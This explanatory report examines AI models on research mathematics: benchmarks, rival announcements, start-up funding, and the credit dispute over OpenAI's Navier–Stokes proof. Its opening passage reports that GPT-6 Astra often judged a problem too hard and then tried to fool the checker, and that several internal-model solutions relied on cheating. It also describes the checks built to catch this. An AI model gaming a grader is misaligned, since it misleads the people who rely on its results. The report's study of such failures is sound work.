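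A model can cheat by sorting the five paths in any order and assigning them the values 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. These values match the polynomial but don't explain it. A Lean proof that the numbers match would not expose the cheat, because they do match. Cainelli and colleagues limit the length of submissions, run them on the same paths in a different order, and ask a language model whether the rule is natural. In a trial with 102 artificial examples, half of them cheats, the language model classified every one correctly. The researchers still require a mathematician to look at anything that passes.

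GPT-6 Astra, which is publicly available, had two hours for each problem, and none of its answers passed both the program and the language-model judge. It often decided that a problem was too hard and then tried to fool the checker. OpenAI's researchers also ran internal models on the benchmark and returned proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten of them genuine and found that at least four relied on cheating. The internal models did much better than Astra, but outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's runs, and the company may have used far more computation than Astra uses in two hours. If OpenAI had announced all 21 solutions without asking experts, it would have overstated what its models could do.

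### First Proof's three batches

First Proof tests a more ordinary part of research. Its questions already have unpublished answers, so every problem is solvable. Nobody has to write the proofs in Lean, because experts read them.

In the first batch, in February 2026, people could attempt the ten problems however they liked, and the organisers did not grade the results. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish which proofs were correct without expert review. Four days earlier, Harvey (2026) had nevertheless published a score in the headline *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. The episode had most of the gaps on Tao's list, and the organisers used it to design a stricter test.

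For the second batch, from March to June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams. A harness is software that calls a model many times, divides up the problem and checks the work. Thirty referees graded 39 proofs, with two or three referees per proof, without knowing which system had written them. As at a journal, they could accept a proof, reject it, or ask for minor or major revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best system passed on six, according to Castelvecchi in Nature.

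The third batch, in October, had ten new problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The organisers deducted marks for wrong answers, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong answer. First Proof reports that GPT-6 Astra, without a harness, solved seven problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

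Astra's solutions cost about $5 each. ProofCouncil solved two more problems but cost $1,852 more, or $926 for each additional solution. Extra gains were also expensive in the other tests, but here the harness improved the citations too, which were adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten answers and four of Astra's. ProofCouncil's writing was still poor, and a third of its responses had negative average scores for exposition.

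First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, at a lower cost. That would put ProofCouncil's earlier score at seven, not six, though First Proof may be counting correctness alone, without exposition and citations. Each batch had only ten problems, and the problems were different, so a gain of two could come from a slightly easier set. The fall in cost is better evidence of progress, since Astra cost less than a third as much as its predecessor.

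Anthropic and OpenAI have given money to First Proof, and Anthropic supplied one of the harnesses in the third batch. The referees did not know whose proofs they were reading. First Proof published the problems, the answers, the referees' reports and the costs, so other mathematicians can check the grades.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The third batch was the first to include a system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The system used Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It cost about $2,000 to run, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. The reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which puts it at least ten months behind. In May, Epoch AI had measured a gap of only about four months across general AI benchmarks.

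A difference of seven correct answers to none is too large to be due to chance, even with ten problems. But the comparison with the leaders includes only one open-weight system, and the same model might have done better with a better harness. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between open and closed models. It gave seven models 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, with up to 12 hours for each. On average, Astra solved 14.0% of the problems, well ahead of the next-best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.0%. The three full-size open models were close behind GPT-5.6 Sol, at between 5.5% and 6.7%.

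However, AI models graded the answers, and three of the four graders were the open models being tested. The results depend heavily on the grader. According to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra solved 18.3% of the problems and the open models between 1.2% and 3.7%. According to GLM-5.3, one of the open models, Astra solved 11.0% and the open models between 6.1% and 8.5%. Either GPT-5.6 Sol was too strict with the open models or GLM-5.3 was too lenient, and telling which would take an expert or a formal proof. The judgments of First Proof's human reviewers are better evidence that open-weight models are far behind at writing correct proofs. The second test suggests that these models may still make useful partial progress, since the graders thought that about three-quarters of Kimi K3's attempts solved the problem or made substantial progress on it.

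### Choosing questions and building theories

All of these tests give the AI a question or statement that somebody else chose, so they don't measure its ability to come up with one. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as celebrated for the questions he asked as for the theorems he proved. They quote Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own work, finding the statements of the crucial lemmas (the intermediate results on which a proof depends) is often much harder than proving them. He describes his research as trying to find the simplest situation that mathematicians fail to understand.

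A pass-or-fail score also misses some valuable answers. Suppose a model showed that an Erdős conjecture would imply the Collatz conjecture, a famous and apparently hopeless problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Mathematicians would often accept this as the final answer for now, because it explains why nobody has made progress. The result would score zero on FrontierMath Erdős because it neither proves nor disproves the Erdős conjecture.

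The problems in qtBench come closest to testing whether a model can invent a concept. For a two-variable version of the staircase polynomials, mathematicians had one rule for assigning numbers to paths and needed a second to pair with it. They took eight years to find one, called the bounce statistic, and its definition led to further work. A model that finds such a rule does more than prove a given statement, but it still starts with a polynomial that mathematicians chose as worth explaining and a list of the objects that should explain it.

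Theory-building is harder to test because its value often becomes clear only later. A good definition shortens many proofs and leads to questions that nobody had thought to ask, but other mathematicians may need years to discover this. Evaluators could ask experts to rate a model's definitions and questions immediately, as First Proof's referees rate its proofs. However, the experts would be predicting which ideas will be useful, and they would disagree more than they do about whether a proof is correct.

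## Whether hard problems drive competition and investment

Solving a famous problem makes the news, which a careful test rarely does. Harris thinks companies pursue such problems for prestige and the investment that prestige brings. If he is right, hard problems make developers compete, and solving one attracts money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. There is good evidence of competition in a few cases, but an effect on investment is harder to establish because AI was improving at many other things while investors were funding it.

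### The olympiad of July 2025

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, the cutoff for a gold medal. About a tenth of the contestants reached that score. The start-up Harmonic also solved five with Aristotle, a model that writes its proofs in Lean. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding* describes Aristotle as the first model to produce formally verified solutions to five of that year's problems.

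OpenAI announced its score on July 19, the day of the closing ceremony, after three former medallists had graded its proofs. Google DeepMind followed on July 21, after the olympiad's coordinators had graded its work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had respected the organisers' request to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that an organiser had asked the company only to wait until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. Harmonic waited until July 28. Because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had equal scores, they disagreed about publicity and courtesy rather than about which model was better.

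### Announcements and responses

Unlike open problems, the olympiad has a set timetable. All the companies there worked on the same problems in the same month, so their results unsurprisingly came out close together.

| Date | Developer | Result | Known response or link to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 19, 2025 | OpenAI | 35 of 42 points at the IMO | Google DeepMind announced the same score on July 21, and Harmonic announced five solved problems on July 28 |
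| May 2026 | OpenAI | Unit distance conjecture disproved | Ken Ono of the start-up Axiom Math called it an "exciting development" |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Jacobian conjecture disproved in three dimensions | None known |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Ten open problems solved | None known |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Partial result on the Riemann hypothesis | None known |
| September 8, 2026 | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes problem solved | OpenAI had started after a rumour about work by an academic and an Anthropic employee |
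| October 6, 2026 | OpenAI | 372 results, including the Unique Games Conjecture | None known |
| October 26, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Exponential Time Hypothesis disproved | Both companies announced it on the same day |
| November 20, 2026 | Anthropic (Levent Alpöge) | Riemann hypothesis proved | None known |
| November 23, 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | VP ≠ VNP proved | The releases were about four hours apart |
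| December 4, 2026 | OpenAI | Exotic four-dimensional spheres constructed | None known |

Navier–Stokes provides the best evidence of competition because OpenAI itself said what prompted it to start. According to Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*, the company wrote that it began "after hearing a rumour" that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had made a breakthrough on a related problem. It then used computing power worth millions of dollars in under 90 hours. The rumour meant that someone else might solve the problem first, but it also suggested that the problem was now within reach, which would have been a good reason to try even without a rival.

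Ono responded to the unit distance result much more calmly. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) quotes him describing Axiom's work as "complementary, but different", because Axiom pairs ordinary journal papers with Lean proofs. Five journals had accepted such papers by late May. A small company that cannot match OpenAI's computing power may do better by offering something different.

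The latest result in the table concerns spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, so any such matching must have something like a crease in it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also report that there are infinitely many. The result is evidence that progress is fast, but not that companies are racing, since no other company is known to have been close to it.

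### The Riemann announcement and Anthropic's share sale

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reports that he had consulted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and acknowledged that people could view the timing cynically. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), he had messaged Amodei four days before trading began to ask about going public. He called the timing "horrible" but said he could not bear to wait longer.

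Investors who bought shares in the offering had committed their money before the public knew about the proof, so the announcement cannot have attracted that money. Earlier results may have helped attract it, and the proof could have affected the share price afterwards. The dates do not show why the announcement came when it did.

### Two releases on the same day

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the famous question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The algebraic version asks how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. The standard example compares two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table, they look like this:

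```text
table:         a  b
               c  d

determinant:   ad − bc
permanent:     ad + bc
```

An n × n table has n! such products. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute, because they let a computer simplify the table row by row without changing the answer. A 20 × 20 determinant takes a few thousand multiplications, although it has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. For the permanent of the same table, a standard fast method takes about 20 million steps, and each extra row roughly doubles the work. VP ≠ VNP means that no method using additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

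张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs about four hours apart, and that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. OpenAI probably had most of its proof before Anthropic published, because four hours is very little time to find, write up and formalize such a result. The differences between the proofs also suggest separate work. 杨 (2026) notes in *Anthropic、OpenAI 各自宣称证明代数复杂度猜想 VP≠VNP* that the result does not directly settle P versus NP.

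Four weeks earlier, the two companies had announced on the same day that they had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the puzzle of setting n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. It holds that the number of steps needed by any method that always works grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Haste could explain the gap, but so could the difficulty of formalizing a long argument.

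If two companies independently reached the same result and each published on a random day of the same month, the chance that they would pick the same day is about 1 in 30. The chance of this happening with two separate results is about 1 in 900, so the release dates were probably connected. One company may have published a finished proof when it saw the other's, the two may have agreed on a date, or both may have responded to the same outside event, such as a journalist's question. Only the first of these is a race, and even a race to publish would not show that rivalry led either company to work on the problem.

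### What investors paid for mathematics start-ups

Investment in start-ups that specialise in mathematics is better evidence of investors' interest in the subject than investment in large developers, because the start-ups have fewer other products to attract money.

| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation | Relevant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July 15, 2025 | Harmonic | $100 million | nearly $900 million | Announced its olympiad result about two weeks later |
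| October 2, 2025 | Axiom Math | $64 million | $300 million | Had started operating in July |
| November 2025 | Harmonic | $120 million | $1.45 billion | Had solved five olympiad problems |
| March 12, 2026 | Axiom Math | $200 million | $1.6 billion | Had a perfect score on the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, and a proof of an open conjecture |
| November 25, 2026 | Sequent | $2.2 million | not given | Builds a tool that searches for proofs that software follows its safety rules |

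Investors put $164 million into Harmonic and Axiom in the two earliest rounds, before the contest results that made the companies well known (Chowdhry, *Harmonic*, 2025; SiliconANGLE, *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics*, 2025). The prospect of such results may still have attracted them, since Axiom was already promising an AI mathematician that would solve the hardest problems.

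Valuations rose quickly after the contests. Harmonic's rose by about 60% in four months, and Axiom's more than fivefold in just over five months. Sacra's *Axiom Math* notes that Axiom had no revenue, so investors were paying for what they expected it to become. Nvidia joined Harmonic's latest funding round in January 2026, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026).

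These sums are small for the AI industry. The five rounds total about $486 million over 16 months. Harris notes that Google spent more than $1 million on AI every ten minutes in 2025, which works out to over $52 billion for the year. At that rate, Google would spend as much as all five rounds raised in less than three and a half days.

Attempts on hard problems are cheap for large developers too. Leech and colleagues estimated that a published result costs between $100 and $1,000. If each of the roughly 4,000 problems behind OpenAI's October release cost that much to attempt, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. This excludes the much larger cost of developing the model, but OpenAI can also use what it learned from that work in products unrelated to mathematics. The direct cost of attempting famous problems is therefore too small to explain the leading developers' spending. At most,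 famous problems influence decisions about how to train models, or make investors more willing to pay for the training.

### How a solved problem could attract money

The most obvious way for hard problems to attract investment is through publicity. Menlo Ventures' *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026) explains why the investment firm led Axiom's $200 million round. It calls the Putnam score the "headline" and says the same system proved a 20-year-old conjecture in number theory that Ono had been unable to prove. This is direct evidence that the firm considered mathematical results relevant. However, Menlo had already invested in Axiom in October, so it had a reason to make the company look impressive, and a public announcement does not show how much each argument influenced the firm's private decision.

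Publicity probably matters more to a start-up than to a large developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can point to its customers as evidence that its technology is good. A company with no revenue has few ways to show this, but a perfect score on a respected contest is easy to explain to an investor who can't read the proofs.

Hard problems can also help companies recruit. Ono, a leading number theorist at the University of Virginia, joined Axiom as its founding mathematician. Menlo says Ono resigned a tenured professorship and his post as vice provost, although other accounts describe him as on leave. Axiom also hired François Charton, who had used language models at Meta to work on old mathematical problems. Specialists like these can judge which questions are worth attempting and turn a Lean proof into a paper that other mathematicians will read. If their results attract money for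 more hiring, the company can grow quickly.

Open problems may not be what drew Ono to Axiom. He had mentored its founder, Carina Hong, when she was a student, and may have joined partly because he trusted her. He had also seen the technology's progress for himself in May 2025, as a judge at a meeting in Berkeley where mathematicians tried to write FrontierMath problems that an OpenAI model could not solve.

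Other mathematicians joined AI companies for different reasons. Tsimerman, who joined OpenAI, told Understanding AI that he wanted to use the publicity from his Fields Medal to direct people into AI safety. Alpöge had worked for Anthropic since 2024, well before his best-known results with Claude. Counting the mathematicians at AI companies would therefore overstate how many joined to work on hard problems.

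Solutions can bring in money indirectly, because problems with checkable answers help train a better next model. Menlo says that Axiom has generated far more formally verified data than people had ever produced, and that it uses these proofs in training. But a million proofs of nearly identical facts would teach a model less than a smaller, more varied set.

The clearest commercial use is checking software. Suppose a program finds the midpoint of two positions in a long list by adding them and dividing by two. If both positions are 1.5 billion, the answer should be 1.5 billion. But a common format for whole numbers cannot hold anything above 2,147,483,647, so the sum of 3 billion wraps around to a negative number, and the program returns −647,483,648. Ordinary tests with short lists would never reveal the mistake.

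Trying every pair of numbers in this format would take almost 600 years at a billion pairs a second. A formal proof can cover all of them at once. The programmer states as a theorem that the midpoint always lies between the two positions, and a system such as Lean accepts the program only if it comes with a proof of that theorem. Here any attempt to prove it would fail because the theorem is false. The method still depends on someone stating the right theorem, just as proving a conjecture does.

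Menlo wants Axiom to formally verify AI-written code. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) describes the company the same way. By Menlo's account, formal verification used to be a market of only a few billion dollars a year, partly because experts had to write about 20 lines of proof to verify one line of code. If models can write the proofs cheaply, many more companies could afford it. Proving a famous theorem then demonstrates this ability to customers who have no interest in the theorem.

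Harmonic has gone further towards selling such a service. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that in October 2026 the company extended Aristotle to C programs and Verilog chip designs, and that it charges customers by usage. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar plan at a much smaller company. These products give investors a plausible reason to value mathematical ability for more than publicity, although neither article shows how much customers pay.

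General-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic now write Lean proofs of famous theorems, which weakens one part of Menlo's case for Axiom. Menlo had written that standard language models could not replicate Axiom's cycle of producing verified proofs and training on them. Customers who want verified code may now be able to get it from a large developer, so progress on hard problems could take business away from the companies that specialise in them.

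Mathematical results may also affect public funding. Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed Understanding AI to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. A solution could therefore help an AI company raise money while making it harder for a university to do so.

### When a competitor pays for the test

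OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is a more direct case of hard problems attracting money. The company paid mathematicians, through Epoch AI, to write problems that its models could not yet solve. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding when it introduced the benchmark in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than earlier models. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper at about the same time.

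OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, while its competitors did not. In January 2025 Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they had not known this. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

Epoch AI apologised. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept that promise, so Epoch AI also prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

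A company can gain from seeing a test even if it never trains on the answers. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would solve 20% of such problems in the long run. On a test of 300 problems, chance typically moves a score up or down by about 2.3 percentage points. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 24% on average. If the developer picks that version and reports its score, the model will look better than it is. When the chosen version is tested on new problems, its expected score returns to 20%.

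Problems that the developer has never seen are a stronger safeguard than a promise about training. For Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld the questions and answers of 20 problems from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro scored better on the withheld problems, which is reassuring about that model but does not show whether access helped o3 or other models.

Epoch AI also tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and the model solved about 10% of the problems, well below the 25% that OpenAI had announced. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But anyone choosing between models needed the lower figure, because it was for the version they could buy.

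Epoch AI's later benchmarks reduce the problem of privileged access by using unsolved problems, which have no known answers to share. A company that pays for a benchmark could still influence which problems go into it, so it remains important to disclose funding and select problems independently.

### General progress as a common cause

AI models could solve more hard problems as investment rises even if neither trend caused the other. Developers have trained models with more computing power and better methods, and these models have improved at programming, research and office work as well as mathematics. Customers pay for the improvements, and investors expect the models to keep improving. A model might then solve a famous problem around the time its developer raises a large sum, even though the investors would have paid just as much without the solution.

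The unit distance result fits this explanation well, because it came from a general-purpose model. The Riemann proof fits too if Yudkowsky is right about how widely its methods apply. The start-ups' valuations are also compatible with a common cause, because investors were paying more for many kinds of AI companies in the same period.

Menlo's account of Axiom suggests that mathematics can also be a cause of investment. Menlo reports "early but striking signs" that a system trained only on logic was becoming able to verify software. If so, practice on mathematics produced a commercially useful skill, and investors had a good reason to fund it. But Menlo gives no measurements. A fair test would compare the system with a similar model given the same amount of training on something else.

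Share prices could help show whether the announcements themselves attract money. One would compare how much a company's share price changed on the day of an announcement with the change in an index of similar companies. If the index rose by 1% and the company by 4%, the announcement might explain some of the remaining three percentage points. The Riemann proof has the advantage of having been a surprise. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, notes that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a solution around 2035. But Anthropic's shares had been trading for one day, so nobody knew how much they normally moved, and one announcement would not be enough evidence anyway.

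For companies without traded shares, one could compare start-ups that recently solved well-known problems with start-ups that had not but had similar products and revenue. If the first group regularly raised more money on better terms, publicity would be a likely reason. Two companies, Harmonic and Axiom, are too few for this comparison, and nobody knows what they would have raised without their contest results.

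Developers' choice of problems is also some evidence of what they want. A developer that mainly wants to measure its model can learn a lot from thousands of obscure questions, as OpenAI presumably did with most of the 4,000 it posed for the October release. One that mainly wants attention would concentrate on the few problems the public has heard of, and would stop when a rival had solved them. OpenAI's sudden effort on Navier–Stokes looks more like an attempt to get attention. To find out which motive is more common, one would need to know how much computing power and staff time each developer assigned to famous problems, and whether those amounts changed after a rival's announcement.

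## Who gets the credit and the prize money: the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's mathematicians turned to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 partly because they had heard that someone else was making progress on it. Their AI agents solved it in less than four days. By then, Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years on a method for attacking such problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to extend that work but had not yet published their results.

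### The equations and blow-up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water or air moves. They apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, at every point of the fluid. For a fluid of constant density that nobody can compress, they are:

```text
∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u  =  −∇p + νΔu + f
           ∇·u  =  0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side of the first line is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. It has two terms because the velocity at a fixed spot can change over time and the parcel moves to spots where the velocity is different. The right side adds up the push from high pressure towards low, the friction with neighboring fluid, and the outside force. The second line means that as much fluid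 enters any small region as leaves it.

A solution blows up if the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. A much simpler example is a quantity y that starts at 1 and grows at the rate y². At time t it equals 1/(1 − t), so it reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and has no value at t = 1. The term (u·∇)u similarly multiplies the velocity by something that depends on the velocity, so fast motion can reinforce itself. Viscosity counteracts this by evening out differences in speed. The Millennium problem is to find out whether viscosity always prevents blow-up. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would expose a flaw in the equations and have no immediate practical consequences.

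### With and without an outside force

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute. It contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

| Statement | Setting | Outside force | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Smooth motion always stays smooth |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | Smooth motion always stays smooth |
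| C | All of space | Any smooth force allowed | Smooth motion can break down |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force allowed | Smooth motion can break down |

OpenAI proved C and D. In its proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it moving, and its speed grows without limit near a single point while the total energy stays finite. This leaves A and B open, because both set the force to zero, and without a force this fluid would stay at rest. A blow-up without a force would be a stronger result. It would refute A and also prove C, since a force of zero is smooth.

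Buckmaster and Alpöge announced such a blow-up on November 20. The next day, Faisal reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) that their 79-page paper depended on a numerical calculation they had not yet released. Their result for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, was more complete. Tao noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof of blow-up without a force, along with a Lean version.

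Statement C allows a force but requires it to stay smooth, so the force does not make the problem trivial. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* acknowledges that any flow of constant density satisfies the equations if the force is defined as whatever is needed to balance them. But for a flow that blows up, that force would normally become infinite too, so the difficulty is to find a flow whose infinite terms cancel, leaving a smooth force.

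OpenAI's model found a vortex that spirals inward while fluid streams out along its axis. Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core of the vortex becomes 10 times narrower and slightly less than 10 times shorter, and the fluid in it moves slightly more than 10 times as fast. The core's volume therefore falls by a factor of nearly 1,000, while the square of the speed rises by a factor of a little over 100. Energy depends on the product of the two, so the core's energy falls almost tenfold.

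The core has to join the calmer fluid outside it, but in the ring between them, momentum would balance only with an infinite force. The model filled this ring with small pulses that alternate in direction. For example, fluid moving outward at one spot might circle the axis one unit faster than average, while fluid moving inward nearby circles one unit slower. These disturbances average to zero, but both carry rotation outward, because (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) are both +1. The pulses can therefore supply the missing momentum, and further corrections leave only a smooth force.

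### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Running all 10,000 for that long would add up to about 100 years of work.

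OpenAI's staff managed this search closely. They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blow-up in the Euler equations without a force, and the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and share them among the groups. The two solutions came at most about 38 hours apart. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

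None of these decisions supplied a step of the proof, as far as OpenAI's account shows, but they determined where an enormous effort went. Buckmaster said OpenAI first told him that the model had been given only the problem statement, and he learned later in the conversation that a team had been involved. OpenAI is more open about the team's part in its published account.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts it at $10 million or more. Even the lower figure exceeds the $1 million prize, so OpenAI cannot have taken on the problem for the prize money.

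### What the proof owes to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Since 2013, most mathematicians looking for a blow-up had simulated a promising flow on a computer and then proved that the numerical errors were too small to matter. In his 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, Martínez-Zoroa instead used proof alone to build such flows from infinitely many layers. Tao (2026) explains that the existing flow rapidly amplifies a small, fine-grained wave. Just before the blow-up, this wave takes over and amplifies a finer one, and so on.

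By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made a version of the Euler equations blow up this way. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces was too rough to meet Clay's conditions. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster took up their approach about a year before the OpenAI announcement. He and Alpöge eventually made the force smooth for the Euler equations and two related systems, with a lot of help from Claude and OpenAI's models.

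Buckmaster gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa credit for the whole line of attack and said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Fefferman called the two men the heroes of the story. The first version of OpenAI's paper is about 165 pages long and has 16 references, none to either man. OpenAI later added references.

It is less clear how much of the proof itself comes from Buckmaster and Alpöge. Quanta wrote that OpenAI had relied heavily on their work, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* called OpenAI's method similar to theirs. Both articles appeared within about a day of the proof, when few people can have read much of it.

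Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have since rewritten the whole argument for human readers. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) explain that the flow amplifies finer and finer layers in the constructions that follow Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, while in OpenAI's construction the pulses supply momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks. Both let a large flow amplify small waves, but Tao observed that the small waves barely affect the large flow in the older approach, whereas OpenAI's pulses are meant to affect it. Lei and Ren relate the pulses to older studies of short waves in fluids and to a technique called convex integration, and OpenAI cited work in both areas.

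Lei and Ren's comparison deserves more weight than the early news reports, and it suggests that OpenAI's proof was not a completed version of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. The pair's larger contribution was to show that adding a force was a promising route when hardly anyone else was trying it. Buckmaster found OpenAI's choice of that route suspicious because he thought a model could not arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement alone. However, statements C and D, which OpenAI had assigned to some of its agents, explicitly mention the force. A paper about blow-up with a force should still have named the people who had produced such blow-ups before.

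### The dispute over unpublished work

The two sides disagree about what they said to each other, but their dates are compatible:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| August 22 | They verify it in Lean and start turning it into a readable paper |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training its new model |
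| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumor that two Millennium problems have been solved, and starts its agents |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician about the rumor |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents solve Navier–Stokes |
| September 6 | Buckmaster and OpenAI's researchers speak twice |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish shortly before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes |

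Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He also says he does not know whether OpenAI used them and is not accusing anyone.

OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before it was public. On September 8 it wrote that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company said Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough but not most of the collaboration, which had lasted about a year.

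Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's training data. The model's argument uses a different mechanism from the pair's, which is evidence that the model did not copy theirs, although their work may still have had a smaller influence. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the practical question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Mathematicians who cannot verify the company's answer have a reason to keep their most valuable ideas out of those tools.

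OpenAI started because of a rumor, but there was other evidence that the problem might be within reach. In June, Howlett (2026) had reported in *Humans and AI race to ‘blow up’ math’s toughest equations* that mathematicians were beginning to name Navier–Stokes as the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tao, quoted by Gizmodo, warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions if a rumor alone can draw a huge AI effort to a project that has not yet matured.

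The rush also made the published mathematics worse. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable but released them early. Buckmaster apologized for one of the three papers, which he called "AI slop".

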